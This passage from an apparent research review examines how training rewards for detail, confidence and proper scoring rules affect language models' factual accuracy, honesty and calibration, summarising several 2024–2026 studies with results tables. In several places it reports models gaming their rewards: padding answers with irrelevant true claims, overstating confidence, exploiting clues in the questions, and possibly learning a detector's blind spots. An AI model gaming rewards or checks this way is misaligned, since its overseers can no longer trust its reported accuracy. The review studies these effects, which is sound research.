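These results also can't rule out the risk that InFact's first stage teaches a model to state details it doesn't know. It trains the model to give the more detailed answer from an answer key, whether or not the model knows that answer. A model that knows only that Obama was born in the United States would learn to answer "Honolulu", and might also learn to add details about other people that it doesn't know. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the trained model's errors. The original model had also been wrong on 84% of these questions, but in 13% of cases the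 trained model's answer was much longer than the original's. They suspect that the trained model had learned to treat length as a sign of informativeness. They did not measure the model's confidence.

### What happens when detail earns more?

Chen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a reward for detail. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write long factual answers. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and searched the web for support. With F supported claims out of T in total, the reward was

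F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0).

The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

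| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

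The last three rows differ only in the weight on detail. Raising it from zero to 0.1 increased supported claims by 52% and unsupported claims by 57%. Precision barely changed, so each claim was about as trustworthy as before, but a typical answer contained six more unsupported claims. The total was still lower than in the original model's answers.

The formula shows why. Suppose an answer has 29 supported claims and 11 unsupported ones, which is close to the average when detail isn't rewarded. Adding another claim raises the reward if the claim is supported and lowers it otherwise. With λ at zero, the claim is worth adding if its chance of being supported is above 71%. The threshold falls to 62% with λ at 0.1, and would fall to 30% with λ at 1. The detail term rewards only supported claims, but a large enough λ would still make it worthwhile to add claims that are probably unsupported.

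Rewarding precision and detail without relevance produced the highest precision in the table, partly because the model padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said it had few details about him and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. This padding isn't dishonest, but it wastes the reader's time, and a score that counts only supported claims would reward it.

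Another approach, used in *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is to reward good writing only if a detector finds nothing in the answer that the source text doesn't support. For one small model, the share of answers with unsupported content on a question-answering test fell from 3.3% to 1.0%, while its creative-writing score rose from 17% to 28%. Compared with this method, adding separate rewards for good writing and supported content led to more unsupported content in summaries, but slightly less in answers to questions and a better creative-writing score. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once. They also used the same detector for training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning what the detector misses.

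### Which rewards damage honesty?

The case is strongest against rewards for confident wording. Reward models tested in 2024 and 2026 scored wrong answers higher when they were stated confidently, and models trained on preferences stated higher confidence that was less informative about whether they were right. This is good evidence that such training causes overconfidence, and moderate evidence that it teaches models to overstate their own estimates. It doesn't show that models assert claims their internal signals mark as doubtful.

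Right-or-wrong grading gives models a clear incentive to guess, and requiring an exact match probably gives them an incentive to guess at details too. Whether a guess is dishonest depends on whether the reader knows it is a guess. The experiments on small models support the prediction of overconfidence, but they don't test whether the incentive extends to details.

Rewards that increase with correct detail and decrease with errors have worked better. InFact and most of Chen and colleagues' reward designs increased correct detail and reduced errors relative to the original models. Weighting detail more heavily brought some of the errors back. This lowered accuracy, but there is no evidence yet that it also made the models less honest.

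None of these studies varied only the reward for detail while measuring honesty. Chen and colleagues' last three models would be a good starting point, because they differ only in that reward. Researchers could ask each model how confident it is in its claims and compare its answers with how often it repeats those claims in new attempts. A detector trained on activations could then check the claims that each model states without hedging.

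Training might raise a model's internal confidence along with its stated confidence, as preference collapse seems to do. The gap between them would then stay small while both became less accurate. Researchers would therefore also have to check the claims against the facts and compare each model's confidence in them with the original model's.

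## Does training on proper scoring rules add skill?

Training a language model on a proper scoring rule usually improves its Brier score, and at least half of the improvement tends to come from better calibration. Most studies that measured discrimination found that it improved too, though generally by less. How far either improvement carries over to a new subject depends on what the model has to judge.

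### Rewarding a forecast after the event

The training questions are about events whose outcomes the researchers know and the model doesn't. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used a program to write such questions from news articles, and showed the model only articles published before a cutoff date. The model reasoned in text, then gave a probability. A second model looked up the outcome in later news, and the training program scored the forecast with the log score.

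The program compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose an event happens, and four attempts gave it probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Their Brier penalties are 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.30. Training makes the reasoning behind the 60% and 80% forecasts more likely, because their penalties are below average, and the reasoning behind the other two less likely. A single outcome therefore pushes the model's forecasts towards 100% if the event happens and towards 0% if it doesn't. Under a proper score, these pushes balance when the forecast matches the true frequency.

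After training on 5,120 questions, Qwen3-32B improved its Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179, and its expected calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. A model seven times as large, without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211. The paper doesn't report AUROC or resolution, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't.

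### Confidence in the model's own answers

Damani and colleagues apply the same idea to questions that already have answers. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, uses the free-form Brier score as the reward, which gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. They compared it with the usual reward, which depends only on whether the answer is right.

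A small model, Qwen2.5 7B, was trained on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. Two thirds of the questions had one or both of those paragraphs removed, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
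| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. The figures for the right-or-wrong reward are what a model would get if it output 100% confidence every time. With 63% every time instead, that model's Brier score would have been 0.233, so about 85% of the difference in Brier score between the two rewards required no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

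The rest required the calibration reward, but the right-or-wrong model already had some of that ability. The probabilities it gave to the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.69 from the calibration reward. The calibration reward may have mainly taught the model to state what its internal probabilities already indicated.

Asking a model to reason more carefully about its uncertainty was a poor substitute for training it with the calibration reward. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

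### When the Brier reward discourages guessing

Chandak and colleagues found a weakness in this reward when they trained their forecasting model, OpenForecaster, on about 52,000 of their free-form questions about news events. They compared three rewards using the free-form Brier score, where higher is better.

Rewarding accuracy alone produced a negative score, worse than giving every answer 0% confidence. Rewarding the free-form Brier score alone fixed the calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its attempts. Adding a point for a right answer cut this to about 4% and made the model more accurate than the Brier reward alone did, with an equally good Brier score.

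Under the Brier reward, a guess with probability p of being right scores p² on average if the model states its confidence as p. A 5% guess therefore scores 0.0025, barely more than the zero for "Unknown". With the extra point for a correct answer, the guess scores p + p², or 0.0525, which is 21 times as much. The best confidence to state is still p, because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence. The incentive to guess also matters for learning, because a model that stops guessing gets no feedback on which of its guesses would have been right. On Damani and colleagues' easier questions, a typical guess had about a 60% chance of being right, so it scored about 0.36 on average even without the extra point.

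In a separate experiment, Chandak and colleagues kept the number of training questions at 20,000 and varied the type:

| Training questions | Free-form Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.009 |
| Yes-or-no only | 0.004 |
| Half yes-or-no, half free-form | 0.065 |
| Free-form only | 0.086 |

Training on free-form questions also raised accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4%. If the untrained model had stated 19.3% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.037, so about half of the gain in score was available without any new knowledge. The other half came from more right answers and from confidence that distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The model's skill, measured against always stating its own accuracy, rose from −0.30 to 0.21. But the test had only 207 questions, so the gain in accuracy is about six answers.

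Flawed questions can cancel the gains from training. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on questions that still contained clues to their answers, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the clues.

### Five proper rules with similar scores

Every strictly proper rule rewards honesty. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice between them still matters. They trained GPT-OSS-120B five times on the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, changing only the rule. They used the log, Brier and spherical scores, and two rules from the beta family, which can concentrate the penalty on a chosen range of probabilities. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 50%.

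The table gives results on 965 new questions. The event happened in 28.5% of them, so always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.204.

| Training rule | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC | Skill over base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 0.09 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 0.19 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 0.18 |
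| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 0.18 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 0.15 |

All five rules significantly improved the Brier score, and four of them roughly doubled the model's skill. To find out where the improvement came from, Turtel and colleagues used the bias-information-noise model of Satopää and colleagues (2021). It assumes that a hidden quantity determines whether an event happens, and that each forecast is an imperfect reading of that quantity. Bias would be adding ten percentage points to every forecast, while noise would be adding or subtracting ten points at random. Information is the part of the variation between forecasts that follows the hidden quantity.

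This split differs from Murphy's because noise hurts both calibration, by making forecasts too extreme, and discrimination, by scrambling their order. A model can therefore rank events better either by learning more or by becoming less noisy.

The next table shows the estimated contribution of each component, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score:

| Source of improvement | Log-trained | Brier-trained |
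|---|---|---|
| Less bias | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Less noise | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| More information | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Total | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The two totals are the same, but the Brier-trained model gained almost three times as much from information, while the log-trained model gained more from steadier forecasts. Someone who needs a single forecast might prefer the steadier model, but steadiness matters less when many forecasts can be averaged, because averaging removes some of the noise.

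For both models, about 60% of the estimated improvement came from reduced bias. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, so they had probably learned that most events in questions of this kind don't happen. The events happened in 27.0% of the training questions, close to the 28.5% in the test. Giving low probabilities more often could make forecasts worse on questions where most of the events did happen.

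The differences between the rules are less certain than the improvement over the untrained model. The main comparison used one training run per rule, and the models differed in how much they wrote, from 363 tokens per answer after spherical training to 2,692 after Beta(8,8). Turtel and colleagues later trained three models with the log rule and three with the Brier rule. The average AUROC was 0.7395 for both, so the Brier rule's lead in the first table was probably luck. The two groups still differed in the type of error, with more information after Brier training and less noise and bias after log training.

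An AUROC of 0.7395 is also only 0.015 above the untrained model's. Asking the untrained model each question five times and taking the median forecast raised its AUROC to 0.742. Three of the study's authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, which has a commercial interest in this kind of training and whose proprietary software produced the questions. *Future-as-Label* came from the same company.

### Better searching or better reporting?

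In these experiments, the researchers' software chose the articles that the model read. Ye and colleagues instead trained GLM-4.5-Air to do its own searching, and rewarded it only for the Brier score of its final forecast. On events from March to May 2026, its score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on the original scale of 0 to 2.

They then saved the articles that the trained and untrained versions had found, and gave both collections to four models that couldn't search. All four forecast slightly better with the trained version's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. Two of the four were commercial models that had no part in the training, so the articles were more useful in general. But when both versions of GLM read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. So roughly four fifths of the combined gain came from turning evidence into probabilities, and the rest from finding better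 evidence. Much of what the trained version had learned didn't depend on the articles, since it scored 0.035 better even without any.

Ye and colleagues also showed how a training program can spoil a proper score. Many programs divide each attempt's advantage over its group by the spread of scores in that group. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, and the model's forecasts cluster closely around 20%. A small change in the forecast alters the Brier penalty four times as much if the event happens as it does if the event doesn't, so the spread of scores is four times as large too. Dividing by the spread cuts the weight of the outcomes in which the event happens to a quarter. With large groups, the model then learns as if the chance were

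(0.2/4) / (0.2/4 + 0.8) = 5.9%.

The distortion grows as the forecasts fall. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, dividing by the spread made forecasts too extreme and less reliable, but left accuracy about the same. Turtel, Chandak and their colleagues all leave out this division.

A method that works for one system may fail in another. When Ye and colleagues trained GLM with the OpenForecaster method, its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one benchmark and worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on another. After training, the model searched and read less, perhaps because OpenForecaster supplies the articles during training.

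### A test on 96,000 biological hypotheses

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a test that lets us apply Murphy's split directly. Each of its 96,000 questions states a hypothesis that a real experiment has tested. The hypothesis is either that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in certain cancer cells, that certain cancer cells need a gene to grow, or that a genetic variant affects a trait. The model sees up to 16 results from other experiments, some of them irrelevant, and gives the probability that the real experiment, whose result is hidden, supports the hypothesis. Half of the hypotheses are supported, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

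Igoe and colleagues, most of whom work at Edison Scientific, trained three versions of the model Qwen3-30B. They trained two on the Brier score, one that wrote out its reasoning and one that didn't. The third was a classifier, trained on the log score, that produced a number instead of text.

| Model | Brier score | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.661 | 0.110 | 0.025 |
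| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.704 | 0.083 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | 0.083 | 0.043 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 0.079 | 0.050 |
| Brier-trained, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.733 | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| Brier-trained, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.002 | 0.058 |
| Classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.008 | 0.079 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well but scored worse than someone who always said 50%. Igoe and colleagues call them underconfident, meaning that their probabilities of support were too low. Such scepticism may be reasonable outside the test, because in the original data only about 9% of the measured drug effects were significant, and cells needed the gene in about 10% of cases. The researchers raised the share of supported hypotheses to 50% for the test. On genetic variants, which came from a catalogue of mostly positive findings, Opus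 5 scored 0.202 and comfortably beat the base rate.

For the Brier-trained model without reasoning, about 77% of the improvement over the same model before training came from reliability and 23% from resolution. For the classifier, the shares were about 65% and 35%.

Recalibration gives a similar result. Igoe and colleagues rescaled every model's probabilities with two numbers per subject, fitted to questions with known answers. This improved Opus 5's score from 0.277 to 0.200 but the Brier-trained model's only from 0.193 to 0.192, cutting the trained model's lead from 0.084 to 0.008. The classifier kept a larger lead of 0.029, so it had learned something that no relabelling of Opus 5's forecasts could supply.

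On genetic variants, much of this came from knowing the subject rather than from weighing evidence well. Before seeing any results from other experiments, the classifier gave the correct side an average probability of 73%, and seeing 16 results added only 5 points. For the genes that cancer cells need, it started near 50% and gained 18 points. About half of the hidden results on genetic variants had appeared as evidence in the training data. Removing the questions about those results from the test changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so memorization can't explain much of the gain.

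The classifier had the best total score, but individual results still shifted its predictions about two and a half times as far, in log-odds, as the outcomes justified. For the Brier-trained model without reasoning, the shifts were close to the right size.

Igoe and colleagues also used the classifier to choose which experiment to look at next, by calculating which result would reduce its uncertainty most. The first experiment chosen this way yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the first choice of the best commercial model. But they measured information by how much the classifier's own probabilities changed, which favours a method designed to change them. The method's lead over Opus 5 was slight when measured by the probability given to the correct answer.

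### What carries over to a new subject

Igoe and colleagues then trained the classifier on two subjects and tested it on the third. The last two columns show how much of the gain from training on all three subjects remained.

| Unseen subject | Brier score, untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Reliability gain kept | Resolution gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
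| Genes that cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic variants | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

Most of the calibration carried over, but almost none of the discrimination did. The result beat a constant forecast of 50% in only one of the three subjects.

Damani and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they tested their model on six sets of questions unlike those it had trained on, including obscure facts, school mathematics and graduate-level science. Its average AUROC was 0.68, almost the same as on the familiar questions, compared with 0.50 for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.54 for the untrained model. Its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21, which left it far from calibrated but still much better than the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, whose error was 0.46.

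The two results may differ because each kind of gain depends on conditions that held in only one of the studies. Damani and colleagues' model judged its own answers, and the signs of an unreliable answer may be similar in history and in chemistry. Judging whether a drug affects a gene takes knowledge of drugs and genes, which training on genetic variants doesn't provide. Calibration is easier to keep when the share of true cases stays the same. That share was 50% in every part of EDB-Bio, and Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why calibration carried over. Damani and colleagues' question sets probably varied widely in difficulty, so a level of confidence that suited one set would have been wrong for another.

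Chandak and colleagues' results suggest that the model learns more than a single base rate from the training. After learning to forecast news events, their model was also better calibrated on three tests of factual knowledge and reasoning, where it had no articles to read. Most of the logical inconsistencies that the researchers checked for in its probabilities became smaller, but the inconsistency between its probabilities for an event and for its opposite, which should add up to 100%, grew by 46%.

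A stricter test of calibration would change the base rate as well as the subject. Igoe and colleagues could train a model on two balanced subjects and test it on drug effects in their natural proportions, where only about one measurement in eleven is significant. A model that had only learned that half of all hypotheses are true would do badly, because it would not lower its probabilities as a model that had learned to judge the strength of its evidence would.
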